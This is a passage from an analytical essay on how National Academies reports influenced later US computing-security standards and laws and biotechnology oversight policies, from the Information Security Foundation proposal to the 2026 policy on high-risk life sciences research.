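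Secure software development seems to be held back more by incentives. Companies often care more about cost and reaching the market quickly than about security. Yet the 2025 committee saw evidence that some newer practices improve both security and programmers' productivity. If so, more research might help less than persuading companies to adopt what already works. Maughan described a similar obstacle in 2004, saying there was no route for turning a decade of federally funded research into commercial products. He had a reason to stress the point, since technology transfer was a major aim of his department's program, but the academies' 2002 review had also found that people often failed to use known fixes.

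The National Academies' *Building a Resilient Digital Future* (2025), which announced the new list, mentions advances in protecting communication channels, managing identity and resisting denial-of-service attacks. Schneider's committee had accused DARPA of neglecting several topics, including denial of service and the infrastructure for cryptographic keys, which underlies much of the progress on channels and identity. So neglect by one important funder in the 1990s did not prevent later progress. Companies may have paid for some of this work themselves, because they lose customers as soon as a website goes down, whereas a hidden flaw can go unnoticed for years.

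A topic can also stay on the list despite successful research if the problem has become harder. Since 2005, cloud computing, global supply chains and the connection of power plants and medical devices to networks have made computer systems much larger and more complex. A method that would have secured a typical system in 2005 might not be enough now.

None of this rules out neglect. DARPA's withdrawal from open, long-term research and the low success rates at NSF probably left some good ideas unfunded. A direct test would need figures for spending on each problem over time, but the budget figures for the 2000s do not break spending down by problem. More recently, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which began as a federal body and is now a nonprofit, reported that national cyber defense was slipping for the first time since the commission's founding in 2019, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace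 Solarium Commission*. It blamed cuts to budgets, staff and diplomacy, but this is too general to show neglect of research because the cuts may or may not have affected research grants.

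## Computing standards and laws after the academy reports

Laws and technical standards are easier than research budgets to compare with an academy report because they are written texts. Four computing reports published between 1991 and 2007 can be compared this way. One proposed an institution that apparently never opened. Officials credited another when they proposed a federal regulation.

### The Information Security Foundation

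In fall 1988 DARPA asked the academies for a research, engineering and policy agenda to make American computing more trustworthy by the end of the century. A committee of sixteen people from universities and industry met six times and produced the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). Besides more research, the committee called for quick improvements by vendors and users, a record of security incidents, a review of export controls on encryption, and a set of "Generally Accepted System Security Principles". It also wanted a new private organization, the Information Security Foundation, to do much of the work.

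The committee borrowed the idea of the principles from accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the generally accepted accounting principles that American companies follow when they prepare their accounts. The committee wanted an equivalent for computers, a published set of features and practices that any serious system should have. The foundation would write the principles, test products against them, track incidents and do research.

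The committee did not think an existing body could do this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lacked the money and the mandate, and the NSA was withdrawing from civilian work. Trade associations depended on vendors, who had shown no leadership in security. The committee also thought government salaries were too low to attract experienced computer specialists.

The foundation would need about $15 million to $20 million a year, the National Research Council estimated. The committee suggested charging large companies $50,000 a year and computer manufacturers an average of $250,000. If 200 of the Fortune 500 and 20 manufacturers joined, subscriptions would bring in

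200 × $50,000 + 20 × $250,000 = $15 million

This reaches only the bottom of the range, and only if 40 percent of the country's largest companies join. Manufacturers would pay separately for product testing, and the government would provide some initial funding. The committee knew that six-figure contributions were hard to get because many other consortia were asking for them and a recession seemed possible. It called stable long-term funding the most difficult part of the plan.

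### Why nobody built it

The first official response was lukewarm. The National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a federal board that advised NIST, listed the foundation in its *1991 Annual Report* (1992) among the subjects on which it would "monitor developments". Willis Ware, the board's chairman, and Stephen Walker, one of its members, had both served on the committee that proposed the foundation. But the board had no authority over private companies' systems, and it was already worried that NIST's own security projects were short of staff.

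The board got a quick result when it made a smaller request. In January 1992 Ware told the White House budget office that most federal agencies had no formal team to respond to computer emergencies. Within a month the office had sent agencies a NIST guide to setting up such teams and asked them to consider it. *Computers at Risk* had also recommended response teams, but the idea was older than the report. The Defense Department had created a team after a malicious program spread across the Internet in November 1988.

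Five years after the report, the private sector still had no central body for computer security, according to *Information Systems Security Board* (1996) from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the president on behalf of industry. NSTAC's task force quoted the 1991 recommendation and made a very similar proposal for a foundation that would oversee a board of seven full-time experts. The board would maintain security principles and license laboratories to put its logo on products that passed their tests. The task force also used the accounting board as a model and suggested government seed money followed by membership fees, but it did not estimate the cost in detail.

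In December 1996 the task force met at a Washington law firm to find out whether industry was interested. Clinton administration officials supported the idea and asked for periodic updates, but wanted companies to lead while the government took "a back seat", according to a mailing-list summary titled *Information Systems Security Board* (1997). The summary mentions no offer of money from either side, and the plan does not seem to have gone much further.

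The NSTAC proposal credits *Computers at Risk* and copies the main features of its plan. This is good evidence that the report had conceptual influence, in that it affected what some people in industry thought was needed. But the country did not get the institution the report recommended.

Lack of money was probably the main obstacle, but weaknesses in the plan made it hard to raise. The plan relied on subscriptions from buyers of secure systems, yet the National Research Council had found that demand for such systems was limited and came mostly from defense and a few industries such as banking. A company that would not pay more for a secure computer was unlikely to pay $50,000 a year to an organization that promoted secure computers. It could also wait for others to pay, because anyone could use the principles once the foundation published them.

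It was also unclear who should carry out the plan. Congress would have to grant a charter, an agency would have to supply the first money, and hundreds of companies would have to subscribe. An existing institution would also have to host the organization while it hired a leader and wrote a budget. The committee feared that a government host would expose the organization to politics, but saw no obvious private group that could host it.

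The comparison with accounting also helps explain the failure. Companies follow the accounting board's principles because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, accepts them as authoritative. The committee said that a government charter and an assured role in testing products would be central to getting companies to commit. The foundation got neither, so it would have been asking companies to pay for rules that nobody had to follow.

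By late 1996 the United States, Canada and four European countries had published a draft of the Common Criteria, a shared method for specifying and evaluating the security of products, according to a NIST bulletin. This gave vendors a way to get recognized evaluations without a new foundation. It probably weakened the case for the 1996 version of the foundation, but it came too late to explain why nobody started the foundation in 1991 or 1992.

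### What happened to the principles

The principles got further than the foundation, at least on paper. Several national and international organizations began work on them in 1992. GSSP/ISSA's *Exposure Draft of the Generally Accepted System Security Principles (GSSP)* was meant to cover both what security professionals should do and what products should provide, close to what the committee intended.

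An international group published versions of the principles between 1996 and 1999. Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, says the effort "failed to prosper" and its sponsoring organization apparently ran out of money. In 2003 the Information Systems Security Association, a professional society, tried again. Tech Monitor (2003) reported that seven companies, including Sun Microsystems and Symantec, sponsored the announcement, and that the project's leader said the group was "writing the bible for information security". The association had already drafted principles for executives and managers, and expected to finish the detailed technical ones, covering matters such as what a firewall needs to do, by the end of the year. Smith describes the version it published as a cosmetic revision of the 1999 document and says this attempt failed too.

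NIST published the version with the most official standing, *Generally Accepted Principles and Practices for Securing Information Technology Systems*, in September 1996. In it, Swanson and Guttman set out eight principles and 14 practices for federal agencies. They credited *Computers at Risk* with identifying the need, and they called one chapter "Generally Accepted System Security Principles", a phrase unusual enough that it almost certainly came from the 1991 report.

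Most of the guidance's content came from sources other than the academies' report. Swanson and Guttman based their principles on guidelines issued in 1992 by the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They were also carrying out a recommendation of the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's program to reform the federal government. NIST might well have published much the same guidance under another name if the academies had never written their report. Smith treats the OECD guidelines as a response to *Computers at Risk*, which would give the report more credit, but offers no evidence except that the guidelines came after it.

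The function of the principles had also changed. The 1991 committee wanted principles specific enough for evaluators to test products against them. Two of NIST's eight principles are that computer security should be cost-effective and that organizations should periodically reassess it. These are sensible rules for managers, but no laboratory can test a product against them. Swanson and Guttman wrote that the principles were not designed to produce specific answers. NIST has since withdrawn the document.

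On the ladder of evidence, the principles explicitly credit the report and their name matches, but their substance matches only loosely. The report probably helped start several projects but had much less effect on what they produced. Vendors were slow to adopt even some of the committee's simple advice. In 1991 the committee asked them to ship systems with the security features turned on, and in 2002 the National Research Council was still asking for this.

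### Export controls on encryption

*Computers at Risk* also asked the government to consider relaxing export controls on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method that uses a 56-bit key. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export only products with keys of about 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. The government kept the limit for years after the report, through most of the 1990s.

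In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but used key escrow: government agencies held copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Companies and civil liberties groups objected. Lin (1993), a member of the academies' staff, announced that Congress had then used the defense authorization bill for fiscal 1994 to ask the academies for a study of cryptography policy. The committee had two years to complete the study after its members received their security clearances, and Lin expected the report in about summer 1996.

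The committee released *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in May 1996. It addressed most of its advice to the executive branch, which could change the export controls without a new law. It wanted the government to relax the controls gradually but not abolish them, and to make products with 56-bit DES easy to export immediately. It opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow, which was untested on a large scale, and suggested that the government first try it for its own communications. Most of the members had received classified briefings, and the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy without secret information. That conclusion made it harder for officials to argue that critics would change their minds if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew.

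The government relaxed the rules in several steps over the next four years.

| Period | Main change | Compared with the committee's advice |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 1996 | Companies may export 56-bit products for two years if they commit to building key recovery, a variant of escrow | Same key length, but with a condition the committee had warned against |
| September to December 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products after a review, without key recovery | Close match |
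| September 1999 to January 2000 | Companies may export retail products with any key length to most countries after a review | Goes further |
| October 2000 | Fewer restrictions on exports to the European Union and several other allies | Goes further |

The first step came only four months after the report, but the administration does not seem to have been following the committee's advice. It offered to permit the export of longer keys in exchange for a form of escrow, thereby promoting a technology that the committee thought the government should test first. A policy that closely matched the advice came more than two years later. By then 56-bit keys were no longer very secure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit DES key in less than three days.

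The changes of 1999 and 2000 went beyond what the committee had recommended, so something other than its report must have driven at least part of them. Software companies had lobbied against the controls for years, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen them. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code, finding that the licensing rules violated the right to free speech. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government had a reason to change the rules before it lost again. Foreign competition was also growing. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 encryption products made outside the United States, so foreign buyers could often get strong encryption despite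 the controls.

The history of the advice also suggests that the report was not the main cause. In 1991, when few people bought anything online, an academy committee asked for a review of DES export controls, but the controls stayed. The biggest change by the late 1990s was that many more companies had money at stake. Banks and retailers needed strong encryption to do business on the web, and the controls were costing American companies sales.

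The report may still have helped the 1998 change happen somewhat sooner or more easily. It came from a group that included former national security officials, so opponents of the controls could cite it without appearing indifferent to spying or crime. But the only evidence of its influence is that the change came after the report and partly matched it, and the other explanations are strong. The controls would probably have loosened by about 2000 even if the academies had declined the study.

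### Health records and the security rule

*For the Record* (1997) dealt with electronic health records, which were then spreading through hospitals and insurers. The committee recommended practices that every health care organization could adopt immediately, and asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to promote security standards. The study's sponsors included the National Library of Medicine, part of HHS.

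In August 1996, while the committee was still working, Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which required HHS to adopt security standards for electronic health information. The report therefore cannot be the reason HHS issued a security rule, though it could have shaped the rule's contents. HHS proposed the rule in August 1998 and published the final version in February 2003. Most organizations had until April 2005 to comply.

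| Practice the committee recommended in 1997 | Final rule in 2003 |
|---|---|
| A named person responsible for security | Required |
| Security training for staff | Required |
| Penalties for staff who break the rules | Required |
| Individual identification of each user | Required |
| Records of who used the system | Required |
| Backup and disaster recovery plans | Required |
| Encryption of patient data sent over public networks | Required only where reasonable and appropriate |
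| Patients' right to see who had looked at their records | Not included |

Most of the items shared by the committee's list and the HHS security rule were standard advice. NIST's list of practices, which came out six months before *For the Record*, also covers user identification, access controls, audit trails, staff training, physical security and plans for disasters. HHS could have assembled much of its rule from that list alone. The committee's most distinctive item, a right for patients to see who had looked at their records, is missing from the security rule. A separate HIPAA privacy rule lets patients ask for an account of some disclosures to outsiders, but generally not of those made for treatment or payment.

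HHS credited the report, which is stronger evidence of influence than the match alone. The preamble to the 1998 proposal cites *For the Record* in support of the department's general approach. The committee had argued that no detailed set of measures could suit every organization, from a rural doctor's office to a hospital chain, but that all of them could adopt some general practices and adapt these to their own risks. HHS said it had tried to write its requirements that way. The citation may be symbolic, but it is specific and appears in the document where HHS chose this approach.

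A committee's influence can fade between a proposed rule and the final one, as happened with encryption. The 1998 proposal would have required encryption for health data on open networks, much as the committee had recommended. The final rule lets an organization use an alternative if it decides encryption is not reasonable and appropriate and documents its reasons. HHS made this change partly because small practices would have had trouble encrypting their email. By then the committee had no formal part in the process, while the organizations that would have to pay for compliance could comment on the draft.

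*For the Record* probably had a modest effect on the rule. Without the report, HHS would still have had to issue a security regulation, and that regulation would have included most of the same practices. The report gave the department a list of practices written specifically for health care and a ready argument for flexible requirements. It was also well timed, appearing seven months after Congress had ordered HHS to write standards and 17 months before HHS proposed them. For the other three reports, no agency had a legal duty to produce the kind of document the committee was describing.

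### Evidence that software is dependable

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) examined software whose failure could kill people, such as programs that control aircraft and medical devices. Many safety standards prescribe the steps developers must follow, such as how to review and test their code. The committee thought following these steps was not enough to show the finished system was safe. It wanted developers to produce a "dependability case", an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the system has the properties its users need.

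The developer of a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein might start by claiming that the pump never exceeds the dose a nurse has set. The developer would then state what the claim assumes about the hardware and the nurse, and show how tests and analysis of the code support the claim. Someone outside the company could look for gaps in the argument. Testing alone is rarely enough. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of realistic testing without a failure, and many systems have to be far more reliable than that.

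The clearest later example in American regulation is the Food and Drug Administration's policy on these infusion pumps. In draft guidance of April 2010, the agency recommended that manufacturers submit an assurance case, which is essentially a dependability case, when they apply to sell a new pump. It kept the recommendation in the final guidance of December 2014. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it may have trouble getting its product approved.

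The agency had a more pressing reason to act than an academy report. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Software defects were among the causes. The agency applied the committee's recommendation to infusion pumps, whose failures had become a scandal, and not to medical devices in general. If the committee had persuaded it of the general principle, one might expect it to have applied the recommendation more widely.

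Assurance cases were also much older than the report. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a "safety case" for each installation. British defense and railway authorities used similar documents. ISO 26262, the international standard for software and electronics in cars, has required a safety case since 2011, but the car industry began developing the standard before the committee reported. Regulators could have learned about the method from any of these sources.

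Aviation changed less. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, came out in 2011 and still consists largely of objectives that developers must meet and records they must keep while writing and checking their code. The industry had a good safety record under the previous version, so the approach seemed to work, and regulators had little reason to adopt one that would require them to judge a different argument for each aircraft.

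The report therefore matches later practice only in general terms, which is weaker evidence of influence than HHS crediting *For the Record*. The report may have made American engineers and officials more familiar with assurance cases, which would be conceptual use. To show that it did more, someone would have to ask the officials who drafted the pump guidance where they got the idea.

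## Biotechnology research and its oversight after the academy reports

In biotechnology, the academies have mostly advised on which experiments scientists should do and what precautions they should take. Rules based on such advice can steer research much as grants can, since scientists tend to avoid work that a funder forbids or takes months to approve. But a report may affect the rules for risky research without affecting funding for research on risk, or the reverse.

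### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA that bacteria would copy. They called the product recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might infect people. Scientists at a research conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the problem, and the academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University.

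The committee published its advice as a letter in July 1974. It asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. It also asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee and consider issuing guidelines, and it called for an international meeting.

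NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Berg's committee therefore got nearly everything it asked for within two years, and no accident had forced NIH to act. But its members had unusual control over the outcome. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique, and Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumor virus. Some of the members' laboratories would probably have held back for a while even without the letter. The letter probably had more effect on their competitors, who now knew that others were waiting, and on NIH, which had a specific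 request to answer.

The guidelines were not law, and Congress passed none of the several bills it considered in 1977 to regulate the research. The guidelines worked because researchers depended on NIH for money. Any institution that takes NIH support for recombinant DNA work must set up a biosafety committee to review such research, according to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. A university that ignored the rules could lose its NIH funding for the whole field, so it had reason to police its staff. Several other federal agencies adopted the same condition. Some companies followed the guidelines voluntarily to show that they met a "gold standard" for safety.

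NIH enforced its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. NIH found that he had broken the guidelines and the rules on human subjects, and he lost some of his grants.

The guidelines also led to some research on risk. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Results like this helped NIH justify relaxing the guidelines over the next few years.

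### The Fink report

Berg's committee had worried mainly about accidents. By 2001 concern was growing about dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that somebody could use to cause harm. Early that year Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to mousepox virus had accidentally made it able to kill vaccinated mice. That fall, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died.

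The academies then appointed a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It met between April 2002 and January 2003 (Shea, 2007, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*). The academies released its report, now usually called the Fink report, on October 8, 2003, and published the printed edition in 2004.

The committee found that existing rules might protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms, but that nobody was responsible for deciding in advance whether an experiment's potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. It proposed adding this question to the review system for recombinant DNA research. Researchers would state on the usual biosafety form whether a project fell into one of seven classes of "experiments of concern". The local biosafety committee would weigh the benefits against the potential for misuse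 and refer difficult cases to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The NIH director might make the final decision.

The table shows the seven classes beside the closest items in a list the federal government used in 2026, when it banned funding for some of this work.

| Fink committee, 2003: experiments that would | Federal policy, 2026: outcomes that include |
|---|---|
| Show how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
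| Make a microbe resistant to useful drugs | Resistance to preventive measures or treatments |
| Make a microbe more virulent | Greater harmful consequences |
| Make a microbe more transmissible | Greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread |
| Change which species or tissues a microbe infects | Changed host range or target tissue |
| Help a microbe escape detection | Evading detection (in the same item as resistance) |
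| Turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon | Greater stability or ability to spread; recreating an extinct or eradicated microbe |
| No equivalent | Making a host population more susceptible |

The review of experiments was one of seven recommendations. Their fates differed widely.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Scientific societies should teach their members about misuse | Partly adopted |
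| 2. HHS should have the seven classes of experiment reviewed in advance | Delayed until 2012 and altered |
| 3. Scientists and journals should review publications themselves | Adopted, but journals had already started |
| 4. HHS should create a national advisory board | Adopted in 2004, with changes |
| 5. The government should rely on existing laws to control pathogens and the people who handle them, with the board reviewing them periodically | The laws stayed, but the board did not get this role |
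| 6. Security agencies should build lasting links with biologists | Still inadequate in 2006, according to another academy committee |
| 7. Governments and scientists should create an international forum | Forum held in 2005, but no common rules |

Scientific societies did some of the teaching. According to Shea, the American Society for Microbiology revised its code of ethics in 2005 to require members to report misuse of microbiology. Fink's committee had wanted societies to hold regular meetings and symposia, which take more work than revising a code. Later federal policies required some training.

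The recommendation on publication mostly endorsed an existing arrangement. In February 2003, eight months before the report came out, a group of journal editors had announced that they would watch for papers that posed security risks. The committee may still have helped protect this arrangement by opposing a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, because it feared that vague restrictions would discourage scientists from working on defenses against biological weapons.

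The academies could do much of the work on the international forum themselves, and in March 2005 they and other scientific organizations held one in Como, Italy. Fink's committee had hoped that such meetings would eventually lead to shared standards for reviewing experiments, but none followed. The committee thought American rules would give little protection without shared standards, because scientists in many countries had the same skills.

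### The biosecurity board

The proposal for an advisory board moved fastest, perhaps because HHS could create one without a new law. On October 20, 2003, twelve days after the report's release, the president's science adviser told a conference that he did not know whether HHS would act on it, but that an interagency team was already studying how the government might set up such a board (Marburger, 2003, *Keynote Address on National Preparedness*). HHS chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity on March 4, 2004. The committee had proposed calling it the National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense.

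At the board's first meeting, a White House official, Rajeev Venkayya, said that the Fink report had informed the recommendations behind the government's biosecurity policy, according to the NSABB's *Summary of Inaugural Meeting* (2005). The board also closely matches the one the report proposed in name, location and duties. Together with Venkayya's statement, this is among the best evidence that an academy report led to a new institution. Venkayya also said that the White House had been discussing dual-use research since the summer of 2003, before the report came out. The government would probably have done something without the report, but it might not have chosen a public board made up largely of scientists.

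HHS changed some of the functions that the Fink committee had proposed for the board. The board's charter listed twelve duties, including writing criteria for dual-use research, advising on a code of conduct and giving guidance on difficult experiments. Most of these correspond to something in the Fink report. But the charter omitted one duty the committee had wanted, which was to advise the government on new research into vaccines, drugs and detectors so that it could direct money toward defenses when a new danger appeared. Of the functions proposed for the board, this came closest to setting a research agenda.

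The board first met on June 30, 2005, almost 16 months after HHS chartered it. That fall, HHS consulted it about a paper describing how scientists had rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The members agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, and asked the journal to print an editorial on biosecurity alongside the paper. Fink's committee had recommended reviewing such experiments in advance, but the scientists had already done this one.

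By April 2007 the board had adopted draft criteria and an outline of an oversight system but had not formally submitted them to HHS. It finished a proposed framework that June. The government did not issue a general policy on dual-use research for almost five more years.

### The H5N1 dispute and the 2012 policy

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The NIH funded both teams. Their work clearly fell within two of the Fink report's classes, transmissibility and host range, yet no federal rule had required anyone to review the plans for possible misuse.

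The biosecurity board saw the papers only when the teams were ready to publish. In late 2011 it recommended leaving out details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, as recombinant DNA researchers had in 1974. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

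The government released its first general policy on dual-use research on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting. Federal agencies had to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment similar to those in the Fink report, but only if the work involved one of 15 listed microbes and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions that received federal funds to conduct similar reviews.

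The dispute over the H5N1 papers almost certainly explains the policy's timing, since the board's framework had been available since 2007 and the government issued a policy within months of the dispute. Kingdon's idea of policy windows would predict this pattern. The academies and the board probably had more influence on the policy's content, because officials who had to act quickly already had a list of worrying experiments. Without the Fink report, the H5N1 papers would probably still have led to new rules, but those rules might have covered different experiments.

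The policy was also weaker than Fink's committee had wanted. The committee thought every institution, including private companies, should have such experiments reviewed, whoever paid for them, and it did not limit review to particular microbes. Officials narrowed the rule to 15 agents, which made it easier to apply but left out most of microbiology.

The anthrax letters had a similar role in 2003. The National Research Council acknowledged that the attacks of September 2001 and the letters had accelerated existing concerns. These events help explain why a committee on misuse was meeting by April 2002 and why the White House was receptive. By the time the report came out, Congress had also passed two laws restricting access to dangerous microbes. Without the letters, the same recommendations might have gone years without a response, as the board's 2007 framework did.

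### A second advisory group

The next major academy report on the subject, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), recommended that Congress create another board, an independent group of scientists to advise the intelligence agencies on future biological threats. The group would have its own staff and money, and its members would see raw intelligence. Stanley Lemon and David Relman, who chaired the committee that wrote the report, were both members of the biosecurity board.

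The committee considered using an existing group instead. The biosecurity board had too narrow a mandate, no independent budget, no power to hire staff, and no protection against being abolished by the government. Since 1998, the Defense Intelligence Agency had run a panel called Bio-Chem 2020, which met three or four times a year. But it mainly served one agency, lacked some kinds of expertise, and did not analyze raw intelligence.

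The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a new panel, the Biological Sciences Experts Group, soon afterward, but it did so administratively. Congress does not seem to have passed the statute the committee wanted. Little about the group's work is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has the access and independence the committee thought essential.

The academy report probably deserves only a small part of the credit. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had recommended a similar group in March 2005, after the failure to find such weapons in Iraq. The White House accepted 70 of that commission's 74 recommendations in June 2005. Lemon and Relman's committee said that it was supporting the commission's proposal. At most, its report seems to have strengthened the case for something the government already intended to do.

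The committee also refused to list future threats, because it thought any list would be out of date within months. It advised the government to look at what makes an organism dangerous instead of relying on lists of named organisms. Federal policy eventually changed in this way. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the government that year replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of research. The change came 20 years after the committee's advice and followed a pandemic, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that the committee influenced the policy.

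### Money for research on biological threats

None of this shows that the reports increased spending on research. According to Marburger, NIH's funding for bioterrorism research rose from $180 million to more than $1.6 billion in two years, although the second figure was a request. The increase was well under way before Fink's committee published anything. The committee cited the new money as a reason for oversight, because more laboratories would soon be working with dangerous microbes.

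The committee said its system would need "significant additional resources at each stage" but did not estimate the cost. Unlike the patient safety committee, it gave legislators no figure to put in a budget. It also asked mainly for reviewers and staff, who have fewer supporters in Congress than a new research program does.

There is better evidence that *Making the Nation Safer*, a June 2002 academy report on using science against terrorism, influenced research funding. Marburger told the October 2003 conference that it and one other report had helped shape the new Department of Homeland Security, especially its research and development functions. He called the academy report "an invaluable resource" for the people who set up the department. The department had about $920 million for science and technology in fiscal 2004, including $88 million for a center to study biological threats and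 $70 million for fellowships and university research centers.

Marburger was a senior official well placed to know, and he gave clear credit, but he named no particular recommendation that the department had followed. He also had reasons to be generous, since he was speaking to a scientific audience at the invitation of Kenneth Shine, who had been president of the academies' Institute of Medicine until the year before. He had also co-chaired the committee that wrote the other report he praised.

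Other evidence supports a more limited version of the claim. The academy committee had proposed a Homeland Security Institute, a nonprofit contractor that would analyze problems for the government, and the November 2002 law that created the department set up an institute with the same name. However, President Bush had proposed the department on June 6, before the academies released the report, and the attacks were the reason for the department and most of its budget. The report probably influenced how the department organized its research more than how much it spent.

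The biotechnology reports therefore had more visible effects on rules and institutions than on budgets. Anthrax and terrorism drove the funding, most of which went to vaccines, drugs and detectors. Much less seems to have gone to studying how often laboratories have accidents or whether reviewing experiments prevents misuse. The mouse experiments of the 1970s are a rare case in which a dispute over rules led NIH to measure the danger.

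### From review to prohibition

Accidents at federal laboratories led to further restrictions in 2014, when the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which give a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments with influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government replaced the pause with a special review in 2017, and in 2024 it combined its policies into one.

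The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. Concern about such work had grown since the COVID-19 pandemic, which some people believe began with a laboratory accident. The order led NIH and other funders to pause 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy aimed at catastrophic risks.

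The new policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of the seven outcomes in the right-hand column of the earlier table. The first outcome also covers "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Existing immune systems might not be able to fight them.

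The seven outcomes are nearly the same as in the 2012 policy, which drew on the biosecurity board's criteria, which in turn drew on the Fink report. Officials have thus used a version of the Fink committee's list for most of the time since it appeared. But the committee wanted experts to weigh each experiment's risks and benefits, and warned that forbidding such work without a thorough assessment could weaken defenses against disease. The 2026 policy instead uses the list to decide what the government will not fund. A report can therefore have lasting conceptual influence even when officials reject its main advice.

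Some case-by-case judgment remains. A single new review body for all federal agencies must consider any project that might produce one of the seven outcomes before an agency can fund it. The body must make sure that the project will not involve the prohibited research. The policy does not mention the biosecurity board that HHS created after the Fink report.

Scientists disagree about how much research the policy will stop. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that it could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said that it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds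 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy's effect depends largely on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences", since many ordinary experiments slightly change a microbe's resistance or host range.

Uncertainty can also deter researchers, because an institution that breaks the rules may lose its federal grants immediately and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Projects that NIH had already paused were to stay paused until it issued its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue theirs. For a laboratory whose grant stopped in 2025, the wait alone could end a project, since its staff would have had to find other work.

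The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, such as designing a microbe with software, unless it involves a foreign country or organization on the government's list of concerns. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology, a topic a 2025 academy report also covered.

Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy works through federal funding. The government only encourages institutions that receive none to follow it, but warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funding. Officials acknowledge that stopping all such research would require a new law. A new policy on synthetic DNA has the same gap. It requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress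 would have to extend the requirement to everyone else. NIH grantees must comply by July 2027, or by October 2027 for machines that make DNA in the laboratory, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

NIH is also replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines. A draft released in August 2026 would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026, *Request for Comment*). Universities would keep their biosafety committees, and compliance would remain "a term and condition of award", according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). Companies that take no NIH money would still not have to comply.

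## Reviews that checked progress on a nanotechnology safety agenda

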